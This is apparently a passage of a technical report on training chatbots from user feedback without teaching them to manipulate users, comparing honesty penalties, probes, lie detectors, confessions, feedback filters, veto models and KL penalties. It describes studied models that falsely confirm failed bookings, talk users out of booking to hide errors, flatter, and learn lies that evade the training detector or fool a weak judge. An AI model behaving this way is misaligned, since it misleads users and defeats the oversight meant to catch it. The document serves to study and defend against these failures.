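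| Vague non-answer | −0.3 | 0% | −0.3 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

Raising λ can't substitute for a better detector. When λ is 1, lying is no longer worthwhile, but omission earns the most reward. The developer would see lies disappear from the logs while the model misled users that way instead, which is displaced behaviour. When λ is 13, honesty earns more than omission, but the non-answer earns more than either, because each false flag on an honest reply now subtracts more than twenty times what deception could earn.

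A constraint has the same weakness. It raises the penalty weight λ only when the detector flags too many replies, so omissions that the detector misses never increase it.

### Where the honesty signal comes from

Developers have four main ways of deciding whether a reply is deceptive.

| Signal | What it works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check against facts or tool logs | False claims about bookings, prices or product features | Covers only what someone has recorded |
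| Language-model judge | A wide range of conduct, including tone | Misses subtle cases, and training can exploit its mistakes |
| Probe on internal activations | Statements that the model itself represents as false | Needs labelled examples and may not carry over to new situations |
| The model's own admissions | Shortcuts that the final answer conceals | Offers little when the model doesn't register its conduct as wrong |

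A check against the log would be hard to beat for the failed bookings in Williams and colleagues' experiment, because the log records the error regardless of what the user knows or how persuasive the reply is. No such record exists for advice about a marriage or for a claim that an essay is brilliant.

A judge can assess those, but with less certainty. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human labels on 20 texts for each behaviour. GPT-4o caught eight to ten of the ten bad cases for four behaviours, but only six of ten for encouragement of unsafe behaviour, which was often indirect or sounded supportive. This is a problem for training on user feedback, because harmful validation usually sounds supportive too. Judges also work better when they have a record to check against. In this experiment the judge had the product description, so it could detect invented features in a pitch.

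### Penalising agreement

Like persona vectors, probes rely on a trait having its own direction in a model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations and outputs a score for the trait. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained one on the activations of a reward model, and subtracted its sycophancy score *S* from the reward *R*:

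corrected reward = R − λS.

The probe's roughly 400 training examples had to separate sycophancy from agreement in general. When trained only on opinion questions, the probe penalised any agreement, even that the earth is round. The researchers therefore added film reviews in which they counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user had misread the review. They chose λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward, which left the original reward with more influence.

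In the test, a user asked for comments on a poem and said that they liked or disliked it. A chat model wrote up to 32 comments, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. They measured how much more favourable the comments were when the user liked the poem than when they disliked it. This gap widened as the number of candidates grew under UltraRM's original reward, but narrowed when the penalty was added. With a second reward model, the gap narrowed even without the penalty, and the penalty narrowed it further.

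This early result shows that a probe can change which replies win. But the researchers never trained the chat model on the corrected reward, so it had no chance to learn flattery that the probe would miss. Later evidence on reward models is mixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removed the agreement direction from several reward models and measured how often each switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong suggestion. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen model, the rate on one test set fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. For an AllenAI model, it fell from 50.0% to 36.2% on MMLU but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% on school mathematics.

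Shapira and colleagues give a theoretical basis for choosing the penalty λ. They prove that the smallest change to ordinary training that stops it from increasing agreement with false beliefs is a penalty on agreement, applied only when the user is wrong. If all agreeing replies receive one reward and all correcting replies another, the right λ is the gap between them, or zero if correcting replies already receive more. In the earlier example of mixed rewards, where flattering gameable users earned 0.05 more than candour, a penalty of 0.05 would have kept the rate at 10% instead of letting it rise to 69%.

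The penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't reduce what is already there. In a feedback loop, using each round's starting model as the baseline would therefore preserve any sycophancy introduced in earlier rounds.

Because using a separate λ for each prompt takes a lot of computation and may not generalise, Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ for all prompts that stops average agreement from rising. But an average can hide increases for some users. In the same example, flattery fell overall even though gameable users got more of it. If every conversation there involved a false belief, average agreement would not rise even without a penalty, so the single penalty would be zero.

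The researchers didn't test either version in training. They also warn that an agreement detector is least reliable when users only imply their opinions or when the model endorses those opinions through selective framing, and that training may exploit the detector's errors.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, did train models on a reward that penalises agreement, among other things. Each question came with one of two reference texts that supported opposite answers, and a user who claimed authority always pressed the same answer. The reward had five terms:

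- resistance to pressure, measured by how far the reply moved from the one the model gave without pressure;
- fidelity to the reference text;
- a bonus for adopting the text's position when it contradicted the user;
- a penalty for hedging and for agreeing with the user's opinion;
- factual correctness, for questions in mathematics and physics.

The design addresses the trade-off that Ma and colleagues found between resisting pressure and accepting evidence. The reply the model should stay close to changes with the text, so a model can't maximise its reward by sticking to the same answer.

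Several of the terms close gaps that the others leave. A neutral reply that takes no position could score moderately on resistance and fidelity, so the researchers added the bonus. Hedged, agreeable replies could still do fairly well, so they added the penalty. Even then, in one unsuccessful set-up, replies shrank to short hedges like the vague non-answer in the invented table, averaging under 60 tokens (fragments of words) by step 400. The researchers dealt with this by first fine-tuning the model on good replies and then holding it closer to that starting point.

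With these fixes, the method reduced sycophancy in all the models tested. On opinion questions, DeepSeek-R1's score for hedging and agreement fell from 0.21 to 0.08, but the language-comparison tool that produced these scores also supplied much of the reward. Stronger evidence comes from a separate test that suggested wrong answers to the models, a form of pressure absent from training. Deference to those answers fell by up to 17 points. However, the reward included no term for user approval, so the honesty terms did not have to compete with users' liking for agreement.

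### Lie detectors in preference training

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests that competition more directly. It considers raters who prefer a lie to the truth unless something alerts them to the lie. A user who is pleased to be told, falsely, that the table is booked is one such rater.

Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a question about them, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI model whether anything has gone wrong lately. The background includes an incident in which an app recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

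1. The researchers trained a lie detector on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using correct labels for 5% of the examples. These stand for careful and expensive human checks.
2. They ran the detector on the remaining examples. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1.
3. A simulated rater chose between the two answers according to these scores, with some randomness. It preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.
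4. They trained the model on these choices, then used GPT-4o to measure how often the model lied on new questions.

A model that lied indiscriminately would gain from this scoring only if the detector caught fewer than a third of its lies, since telling the truth scores 1 and the average lie scores 2(1 − *t*) − *t* when the detector catches a share *t*. Yet with one method, models lied in most of their replies even when the detector caught as many as 70% of the lies in the dataset, because training had favoured the kinds of lie that the detector missed.

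Three conditions decided whether models became honest or evasive.

- *The detector's sensitivity.* With a detector that caught 95% of lies, a model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, lied in 8% of its replies. With one that caught 57%, the figure was 93%.
- *Exploration during training.* GRPO has the model write new replies and scores them, so it can discover what earns a high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed set of pairs. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of sensitivity.
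- *The KL penalty.* A stronger charge for moving away from an honest starting model kept GRPO-trained models honest even with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less.

The detector used in training missed almost all of the evasive models' lies. A developer who relied on it to check the finished model would have concluded that the training had worked, when the training had only hidden the behaviour. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training. They also found that, at a given detector sensitivity, a more accurate reward model generally led to more deception because the reward model learned more precisely which lies went undetected.

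The conditions for honesty are difficult to meet when training on user feedback. Each round collects ratings on replies the current model has just written, so the model explores from round to round even if each update uses a fixed dataset. The starting model may already have drifted, and staying close to it would then preserve the drift. The detector's sensitivity must also hold for the product's own conversations, where deception is less clear-cut than in DolusChat, because the experiment counted a reply as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradicted it.

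The results come from one dataset and small models, with simulated raters. Larger models may be easier to probe, but Cundy and Gleave also expect them to learn from fewer undetected lies. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

### Confessions

A model's own account of its conduct might reveal deception that an outside detector misses. But penalising the model for what it admits gives it an incentive to admit nothing. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this by rewarding the account separately from the conduct it reports.

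After the model has answered, it is instructed to write a confession. It lists the instructions that applied to its answer, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this report only for honesty and completeness. The score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so admitting to a violation does not reduce that reward. Willison (2026) quotes Boaz Barak and three OpenAI colleagues, who compare the method to an "anonymous tip line", except that a model that reports itself also keeps the reward for what it did.

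OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it did nothing wrong. The share of violations it failed to confess therefore depends on how often it broke instructions. It would be one in ten if the model broke them in 44% of cases, but two in five if it broke them in only 11%.

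In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the answers increasingly fooled the judge and their true accuracy fell. But the confessions improved, until the model admitted to nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a consistent story.

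User ratings are also a weak judge, so the result is encouraging for anyone who trains on them. But confessions only reveal bad behaviour, and the answers in that experiment kept getting worse. If the developer then deducts admitted violations from the reward for the answer, that reward is no longer separate from the confession, and the model is penalised for confessing.

It is also doubtful whether a model trained on user feedback would confess to manipulation. OpenAI reports that most missed confessions occurred because the model did not recognise its mistake. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to reason aloud, it nearly always described its harmful advice as good for the user. Such a model might report, consistently with that reasoning, that it had followed an instruction to act in the user's interest. Confessions are more promising for false bookings, because the model can report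 the tool's error message. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and did not test it on a model trained to win users' approval.

### True replies that still manipulate

Most of these signals target false statements or agreement with a false belief. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for detecting deception, covers only statements the model believes to be false and explicitly excludes misleading but true ones. This restriction makes the results easier to interpret but leaves out much of the behaviour that user feedback can reward.

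In one example from El and Zou, a sales pitch for a watch case did not mention the material before training. After one kind of training, the pitch promised "high-quality materials". After the other, it said the case was silicone, which the product description did not say. A fact check would catch the silicone claim. It would have trouble with "high-quality materials", which is too vague to be false but still raises the buyer's expectations. If a penalty removes only claims that a fact check can catch, training can still reward vague ones.

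A model can mislead through emphasis without making even a vague claim. If a transplant patient asks about skipping a dose, the model might reply that many people miss one occasionally and feel well the next day. Both statements may be true, but the reply omits that missed doses raise the risk of losing the organ. Similarly, a booking assistant can steer users away from booking without saying anything false about the failed tool. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a form of sycophancy that works this way, in which the model suppresses evidence against the user's view, or builds its answer around the user's assumptions, without saying that it agrees.

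A developer could look for false impressions instead of false sentences. A second model or a panel of people would read the reply and estimate the risk of skipping a dose, and the developer would compare their estimate with the medical evidence. If this raised the share of misleading omissions that the detector flags from 10% to 50%, the necessary λ would fall from 12 to about 1.3. However, the method needs a known answer and a reader who resembles the user, since an anxious patient and a careless one may take different impressions from the same words. A crude version would also reward long lists of warnings, because a reply that mentions everything is unlikely to be flagged for omission.

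Engagement-seeking that relies on timing is even harder to penalise with an honesty term. Suppose a lonely user tells a companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and it replies that it has just noticed something interesting in her sister's message. This may well be true. If it is, and she stays for another hour, she has been told nothing false and has formed no mistaken belief, so an honesty term has nothing to penalise. To discourage the reply, the developer would have to decide whether the extra hour was good for her and include a measure of that in the reward.

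## Filtering user feedback before training

Filtering removes some of the user feedback before the model trains on it. Unlike honesty terms, it does not change the reward for a reply. A developer can filter in three ways, which address different problems.

| What the developer removes | Example | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable ratings | Sarcastic thanks that software has recorded as praise | Sincere praise for a booking that doesn't exist |
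| Unreliable or hostile raters | An account that approves false claims on purpose | Harmful replies that ordinary users like |
| Harmful conversations, whatever their rating | Encouragement to keep gambling, with a thumbs up from the gambler | Harm that the filter doesn't recognise |

### Unreliable ratings

Rating buttons produce so little feedback that discarding much of it would leave a developer with too little to train on. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that over nine weeks, 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, rated only about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), spread over 2% of conversations. A developer who wants more can infer feedback from what users write next, such as "that fixed it" or a repeat of the same request.

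Inferring feedback introduces its own errors. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled the user messages in 109 real conversations, then had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in them. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A current model would probably do better.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which a model first decides whether each user reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort count as unclear. The model then scores only the clear verdicts, from 0 for a wrong result to 100 for one that is exactly right.

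This should prevent many misreadings, but it doesn't help against feedback gaming. If the couple with the imaginary restaurant table write "Perfect, that's just what we wanted", their verdict is clear and would probably score 100, even though they are approving of a lie.

A filter can even increase the reward for engagement-seeking. *WildReward* (2026) sorts user reactions into five levels of satisfaction and defaults to neutral when the evidence is weak, but it also counts relevant follow-up questions as implicit positive feedback. This is reasonable when a student wants to know more about photosynthesis, but it also rewards the model for incomplete answers, as any reward for continued conversation does.

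*WildReward* treats complaints after a correct refusal as noise, because people often react badly to such refusals. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with praise. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than others, and the examples they read included users praising models for complying with improper requests. Removing only the complaints would leave this praise in the data. It would also affect few conversations, since refusals made up less than 3% of replies in every group the researchers examined.

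Meta's developers had far more data, but *CharacterFlywheel* reports that their user signals remained noisy despite extensive filtering. This noise was one reason they relied mainly on annotators.

### Unreliable and hostile raters

Some users deliberately give wrong feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one user with no special access could lastingly change what a model asserts with a small number of ratings.

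A developer can limit such attacks by capping how much each account contributes. If no account may supply more than five ratings, an attacker who needs 300 has to run 60 accounts, which is harder but still possible. Meta's team applied a similar rule to its AI characters, none of which could supply more than 3% of the curated conversations.

A developer can also drop feedback from users whose ratings often conflict with everyone else's on similar replies. In the invented population at the start, ordinary users rated validating replies 0.2 and gameable users rated them 0.9. Dropping the gameable users' ratings as outliers would remove the reward for validation and the incentive to find such users. The developer wouldn't have to work out whether an outlier was malicious or just trusting.

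Filtering out ratings that disagree with the majority only works if most users are right. Suppose the booking assistant gives 1,000 people a false confirmation, and 20 of them ring the restaurant before they rate the assistant. Those 20 give a thumbs down and the other 980 give a thumbs up, so the filter discards the only informed ratings. It would do no better against flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people in general rated endorsing replies more highly, so the filter may discard ratings from the few who would rather hear the truth.

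### Four veto models

A developer can avoid relying on the majority by judging the conversation itself. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations from their four settings, however highly the simulated users had rated them. They tried four designs of this veto.

- *General prompt.* The veto model decides whether the chatbot's replies were harmful, problematic and inappropriate. The researchers discard the conversation if the answer is yes.
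- *Constitution-like prompt.* The veto model checks the replies against ten groups of guidelines, on matters such as honesty, privacy, discrimination and medical advice.
- *Five-point score.* The veto model rates harm from 1 to 5. The researchers average over the probabilities it gives to each rating, as they did with the simulated users' scores, and discard any conversation above 2.
- *Negative examples.* The veto model uses the general prompt, but the researchers add the vetoed conversations to the thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them.

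Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no design was clearly best. The five-point score and negative examples each had advantages, but these didn't seem to add together when the researchers used both.

The booking setting surprised the researchers most, because they had expected filtering to work there as long as the veto model could see the tool calls. They showed it the calls and the error messages, and told it that hiding an error from the user was an example of deception. After training with this filter, the chatbot no longer claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, but it had learned to talk users out of booking instead.

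One of their examples involves a user who wants to fly from San Francisco to Bali in June, and who has mentioned being nervous about the monkeys at the temples. The flight search fails. The researchers had three versions of the model write out a plan before replying:

- The original model planned to apologise for the error.
- The model trained on unfiltered feedback planned to leave the error out and describe the beaches.
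- The model trained with a veto planned to suggest other dates or destinations, where the user might meet fewer monkeys.

This is displaced behaviour, and it is harder to discover than the lie. A traveller who was falsely told that a ticket was booked will find out at the airport, if not before, but one who has decided against going to Bali may never learn that the search failed. The displaced behaviour may also do less harm in each case, since missing a trip is usually better than being stranded at the airport.

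The tool's error message may have encouraged this particular trick. It included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error, so a chatbot that steered people away from booking was partly following that instruction. But hiding the error was not part of the instruction. With a different message, the model might have learned to hide errors in some other way.

### Why the filters failed

Williams and colleagues report that, in therapy-like talk and political questions, the veto model detected harm well, and the conversations it let through were much less problematic than the chatbot's average output. The chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies, even though its positive examples came only from borderline cases that the veto model had passed as harmless.

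One plausible reason filtering can fail is that, among the examples that pass the filter, users still rate the more harmful replies higher. Suppose that the remaining thumbs-up examples have an average harm score of 1.8 and the remaining thumbs-down examples an average of 1.1. Every example is below the cut-off of 2, but the model still learns from them that more validation is better, and it sees no examples of too much. If the model later produces replies that score 3 or 4, the filter discards them, so training never corrects them. Using the discarded conversations as negative examples would provide that correction, though this design was not clearly better overall.

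The veto model missed much of the harm in conversations about bookings and risky acts, so problematic behaviour was still common in the conversations it passed. It had trouble detecting subtle steering, such as leaving out the drawbacks of skipping a medicine.

The share of conversations that the filter discards would rise if the model extrapolated from borderline cases and produced more overt harm, and would fall if the model found a form of manipulation that the filter misses. A rising share is therefore a warning, but a falling share could mean either that the model has improved or that it has learned to evade the filter. In most of the experiment's settings, the filter discarded a large share of the conversations.

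### How a filter changes the mix

A hypothetical example shows how a model can still learn to manipulate users after a filter removes most harmful conversations. Of 1,000 conversations, 100 are overtly harmful and 20 subtly harmful, and users rate all 120 above the rest. The filter catches 95% of the overt cases and 20% of the subtle ones, and never discards a harmless conversation. As in the experiment with simulated users, the developer uses the top-rated sixteenth as positive examples.

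| | Without a filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly harmful conversations | 100 | 5 |
| Subtly harmful conversations | 20 | 16 |
| Subtle share of all harmful conversations | 17% | 76% |
| Positive examples | 62 | 56 |
| Harmful positive examples | 62 (100%) | 21 (38%) |

The filter removes 99 of the 120 harmful conversations and cuts the number of harmful positive examples by two thirds, but it increases the number of subtle ones. Without the filter, there is room for only 62 of the 120 harmful conversations among the positive examples, and about 10 of those 62 are subtle if all 120 are equally well rated. With the filter, all 16 remaining subtle conversations become positive examples.

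Suppose the model then shifts towards what training rewarded, so that the next 1,000 conversations include 20 overtly and 100 subtly harmful ones. The filter catches 39 of these 120 and misses 81, of which 80 are subtle. Those 81 are more than enough to fill all 60 places for positive examples. The share of conversations it vetoes has fallen from 9.9% to 3.9%, which the developer might well take as a sign of progress.

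Catching every case of overt harm would achieve little, because 16 of the 56 positive examples in the first round (29%) would still be harmful. If the filter still missed 5% of the overt cases but caught 80% of the subtle ones, 9 of 55 (16%) would be harmful. A developer who evaluates a filter mainly on overt examples would therefore be improving it where there is less to gain.

### Stronger judges

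GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and a current judge would probably recognise more of the steering. But recent evidence suggests that strong judges can overlook faults that users have noticed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected complaints from real conversations and had two models revise the replies, with and without the complaint. The larger model addressed 89% of the complaints when given them and 70% when not, and the smaller one addressed 53% and 26%.

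The researchers then looked at cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, which revision was better, without showing it the complaint. It chose the fixed revision in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

Those two figures are uncertain because the researchers used a language model to judge whether a problem had been fixed, and in real conversations its verdicts agreed poorly with human ones (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better (0.81) when they ran the test on errors they had planted. On those errors, the judge chose correctly in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one, so it was still unreliable on the problems that the larger model couldn't fix without help.

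A reward model's preferences can change considerably when it sees the user's complaint. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare replies that a strong language model had written from scratch with replies it had written in response to the complaint. In one of their datasets, the reward model preferred the second kind in 19% of cases when it didn't see the complaint and in 48% when it did. This is a reason to show a veto model whatever the user wrote afterwards, although a user who was manipulated and is satisfied will have written nothing useful.

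A judge may also share the weaknesses of the model it is checking. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare another model's attempts to fix planted errors. Gemini chose the correct version 88% of the time when it had fixed the error unaided, but only 72% when it had needed the user's feedback. These tests involved ordinary mistakes, such as a swapped name or a missing condition, but if the same holds for manipulation, a developer who uses the chat model to filter its own training data would get the weakest filtering where the model most needs correction.

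Training can also select for behaviour that even a stronger judge misses, as it did with lie detectors in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. Discarding a conversation puts less pressure on the model than penalising it, but the model still learns only from conversations that got past the judge.

### The cost of discarding dissatisfied or unusual users

If judges overlook faults that users notice, a developer who drops complaints because the judge disagrees with them will lose some of the most informative feedback. Dropping all complaints about refusals can also remove useful feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that, on real users' messages, the rate at which Meta's characters wrongly refused harmless requests fell from over 20% to under 5% across the versions it describes. In the early versions, a filter that treated every such complaint as noise would have removed evidence of a real fault.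 *WildReward* limits the rule to correct refusals, but this requires a way to decide which refusals are correct.

Other complaints are valid only for the person who makes them, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to identify the complaints that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and 47.9% qualified. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications. Leaving out the rest makes sense when training a model that everyone shares. Applying the same test to praise might also exclude some of the approval users give to responses that validate them personally. But people with uncommon needs would then have to repeat them in every conversation, because their feedback would never change the default.

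A veto model can also exclude feedback from people who discuss particular topics. Under the constitution-like prompt, it should object to medical advice and to anything that might offend a sensitive audience, including children. Taken literally, this could exclude a sound conversation about withdrawal symptoms. Suppose the filter in the invented example wrongly discards 44 of the 880 harmless conversations, or 5%. If all 44 come from the 60 harmless conversations about addiction, that topic loses almost three quarters of its good examples. The overall error rate would look tolerable, but the model being trained would have little feedback on how to help people with an addiction.

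Excluding feedback from users who seem gameable protects them from a model that would learn to exploit their approval, but it also discards their complaints when the model treats them badly. A developer could send these complaints to human reviewers instead of training on them, because a gameable user may give a thumbs down to a candid reply, and training on that rating would discourage candour.

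### Making filters more effective

The wording of the filter's question may matter as much as the strength of the judge. GPT-4o-mini did not filter out the steering when used as a veto model. The researchers also used it to measure the trained models' behaviour, with prompts about specific tricks, and it detected the steering when asked how far the chatbot tried to talk the user out of booking without mentioning the failure.

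A developer can write such a question only after noticing the trick, and by then the model may be learning another. It is safer to specify what an honest reply must contain. For bookings, the developer could discard any conversation in which the log shows an error that the chatbot doesn't mention. This covers the false confirmation, the monkeys in Bali and any other way of hiding the failure, including ones nobody has thought of. Advice on risky acts has no log, but a developer could require replies to state the main risk of each act, at least for medicines and other subjects where experts agree on the main risk.

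Harm that a model learns from borderline cases needs a different remedy. The developer could choose thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples with the same average harm score, so that the thumbs-up replies are no longer more harmful on average. In the earlier illustration, this would mean replacing averages of 1.8 and 1.1 with, say, 1.3 and 1.3. None of the four veto designs did this. Matching the averages would only work for harm that the scorer can measure, so it suits therapy-like talk better than bookings.

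Less extreme selection would also help. In the example of 1,000 conversations, the 21 harmful ones that pass the filter make up about 2% of what remains, but 38% of the positive examples, because the developer keeps only the top sixteenth. If the developer instead drew 56 positive examples at random from the top half, about three would be harmful. But these examples would give a weaker signal about what users like, so the model would improve more slowly in harmless ways too.

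The developer should also compare what the filter keeps with what it discards. Meta's team did this for style, by measuring whether features such as greater length, emojis and stock phrases were more common in the candidate replies it accepted than in those it rejected. A booking company could track how often well-rated replies suggest other dates or destinations after a tool error. A sudden increase would strongly suggest that the chatbot had found a new way to hide failures.

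A filter trained on past conversations will need regular updates. One of Meta's preference models, trained on data up to September 2024, predicted annotators' choices with 73% accuracy on September's recorded conversations but only 57% on October's, where guessing would have scored 50%. Predicting which reply is more engaging is a different task from recognising harm, but a harm filter also has to deal with a chat model that changes in response to it.

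Finally, people can read some of the conversations that pass, and they should start with the best-rated ones. In the first round of the invented example, ten conversations drawn at random from everything that passed the filter would have about a 21% chance of including a harmful one. For ten drawn from the positive examples, the chance would be more than 99%, though the reader would still have to recognise the harmful conversation.

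## Limiting optimisation and what the model knows about the user

Filtering depends on a person or model recognising harmful conversations. A developer can also limit how far training moves the model, whatever users reward, or limit what the model can find out about the user. These two defences do not require that recognition, but they also do not distinguish manipulation from improvement.

### The KL penalty

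A KL penalty is a charge for moving away from the starting model's behaviour. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a given prompt, it is the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the replies that the new model writes. Training then maximises the average reward minus the penalty:

average of R − β · KL,

where *R* is the reward and β is the price of moving. In theory, the best solution makes the new probability of each reply proportional to

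old probability × exp(R/β).

(In the earlier formula for the odds of flattery, β was the strength of optimisation, so it was the inverse of this β.)

Suppose that a manipulative reply starts with a probability of 1% and earns a reward 1 higher than the alternatives. In another conversation, a useful reply, such as asking which airport the user prefers, also starts at 1% but earns only 0.5 more. After training, their probabilities are:

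| β | Manipulative reply | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 60% |

The penalty slows both changes, but slows the useful one more because users reward it less. No value of β would reverse that order. A developer who sets β high enough to keep the manipulative reply rare also gives up most of what users could have taught the model.

The starting probability matters too. If the manipulative reply had started at a probability of one in a million, it would have risen to only 2.2% at β = 0.1. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy, which training hardly amplifies when the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief. A KL penalty therefore works best on a model that already behaves well. But at β = 0.1, a tenfold cut in the starting probability offsets a reward advantage of only 0.23. In Williams and colleagues'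 experiment, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model behaved well and the training method, KTO, has its own setting for staying close to a reference model.

A feedback loop can also weaken the penalty. If the developer measures distance from the latest model instead of the original one, the multipliers compound. At β = 0.5, the manipulative reply's probability rises to 7% in the first round, 36% in the second and 80% in the third. After five rounds it reaches 99.6%, as it would after one round at β = 0.1. Developers may have good reasons to reset the reference this way. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resets improved results on a summarisation task. They also note that a KL penalty slows training and may not improve performance,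 and that some recent projects have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards.

Average KL is a poor way to detect targeted harm. Raising the probability of a manipulative reply from 1% to 99.6% adds about 4.6 units of KL in each affected conversation. If those conversations make up 2% of the total, they add only 0.09 to the average. A harmless change of style, such as raising the share of friendly sign-offs from 10% to 50% in all conversations, would add 0.51, more than five times as much.

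### Stopping early

Early stopping ends training before the model has moved far. In a simulation, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that a KL penalty has a similar effect. They used a large reward model as a "gold standard" in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on data it labelled. When they optimised language models against the smaller ones, the gold score rose at first and later fell. At a given distance from the starting model, adding a KL penalty raised the score on the small reward model but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would have done. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

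In that experiment, the gold score can be used to decide when to stop training. But a developer training on user feedback has mostly the users' ratings to go on, and in Williams and colleagues' runs these were highest for harmful versions. An earlier version would have given less extreme advice, so early stopping could prevent manipulation that takes many rounds to develop, such as detailed advice on committing a crime. It would do little to prevent flattery, which a model can produce from the start.

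Even a trustworthy measure of average benefit could be misleading. When 2% of the simulated users were gameable, ordinary users' ratings rose during the same training that taught the model to exploit the gameable ones. A developer who stopped training at the peak of average benefit might therefore stop well after the harm had begun. A safer approach would be to track a specific behaviour, such as how often the booking assistant reports a failed tool call, and to stop training when that rate falls.

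A model's distance from its starting point does not directly measure how dangerous it is. Gao and colleagues observe that a well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if a reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but not rare enough to ignore, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the model it started from. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, which is reassuring. A thumbs up also has a maximum value, but time spent in a companion app has a much higher one, so a developer who trains on raw session length has more reason to worry.

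Some newer methods try to avoid the reward model's errors instead of keeping the model close to its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues train the model towards regions where small changes don't alter the reward sharply, because a sharp peak often indicates an error. Their method performed better than a KL penalty in several experiments, and it prevented models from fooling a language-model judge on maths problems. But they don't show that it avoids errors spread over a wide, flat region. User approval of flattery probably produces errors of this kind, since many differently worded compliments please many people.

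### Choosing the best of several replies

Meta's team ranked candidate replies to choose training data. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and show the user the highest-scoring of *N* candidates. This makes any reply at most *N* times as likely as before, and the developer can switch it off. The developer loses both advantages if they train the next model on the selected replies.

Suppose again that a manipulative reply has a starting probability of 1% and always scores highest. The chance that the best of N candidates is manipulative is 1 − 0.99^N, or 4% with four candidates, 15% with 16 and 63% with 100. This chance depends only on how the candidates rank, so with 16 candidates it would still be 15% if the manipulative reply scored just 0.01 above the others. Training with β = 0.1 would barely change the reply's probability in that case.

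This method works well against behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. One of Williams and colleagues' trained models told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that selling medicine from her pharmacy was a clever plan, and advised her on how to avoid being noticed. A safety-trained model would rarely write such a reply, so choosing among 16 of its replies would rarely find one. The method works less well against ordinary flattery. In the earlier example, where one reply in ten was flattering, the best of 16 would be flattering 81% of the time.

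Choosing from more candidates can also make replies worse by the developer's own standard. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. Training the reward model on more comparisons helps only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the best achievable gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The pattern was the same for best-of-*N* selection and for an approximation of the KL-penalised optimum, so switching between them would not avoid it.

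### Approving single steps

Some manipulation takes several replies. A companion chatbot might first make a user doubt her friends. She dislikes that reply and rates it low, but she comes to rely on the chatbot more and rates its later replies higher. Suppose three honest replies would get 0.6 each, or 1.8 in total, while the manipulative sequence would get 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, or 2.2 in total. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first reply with the later ratings, so it can teach the model to manipulate users this way.

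Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, propose removing that credit. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, the model is trained to maximise

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually follows. In the companion example, the first manipulative reply earns 0.4 against 0.6, and it would pay only if the overseer thought that doubting her friends would do the user good.

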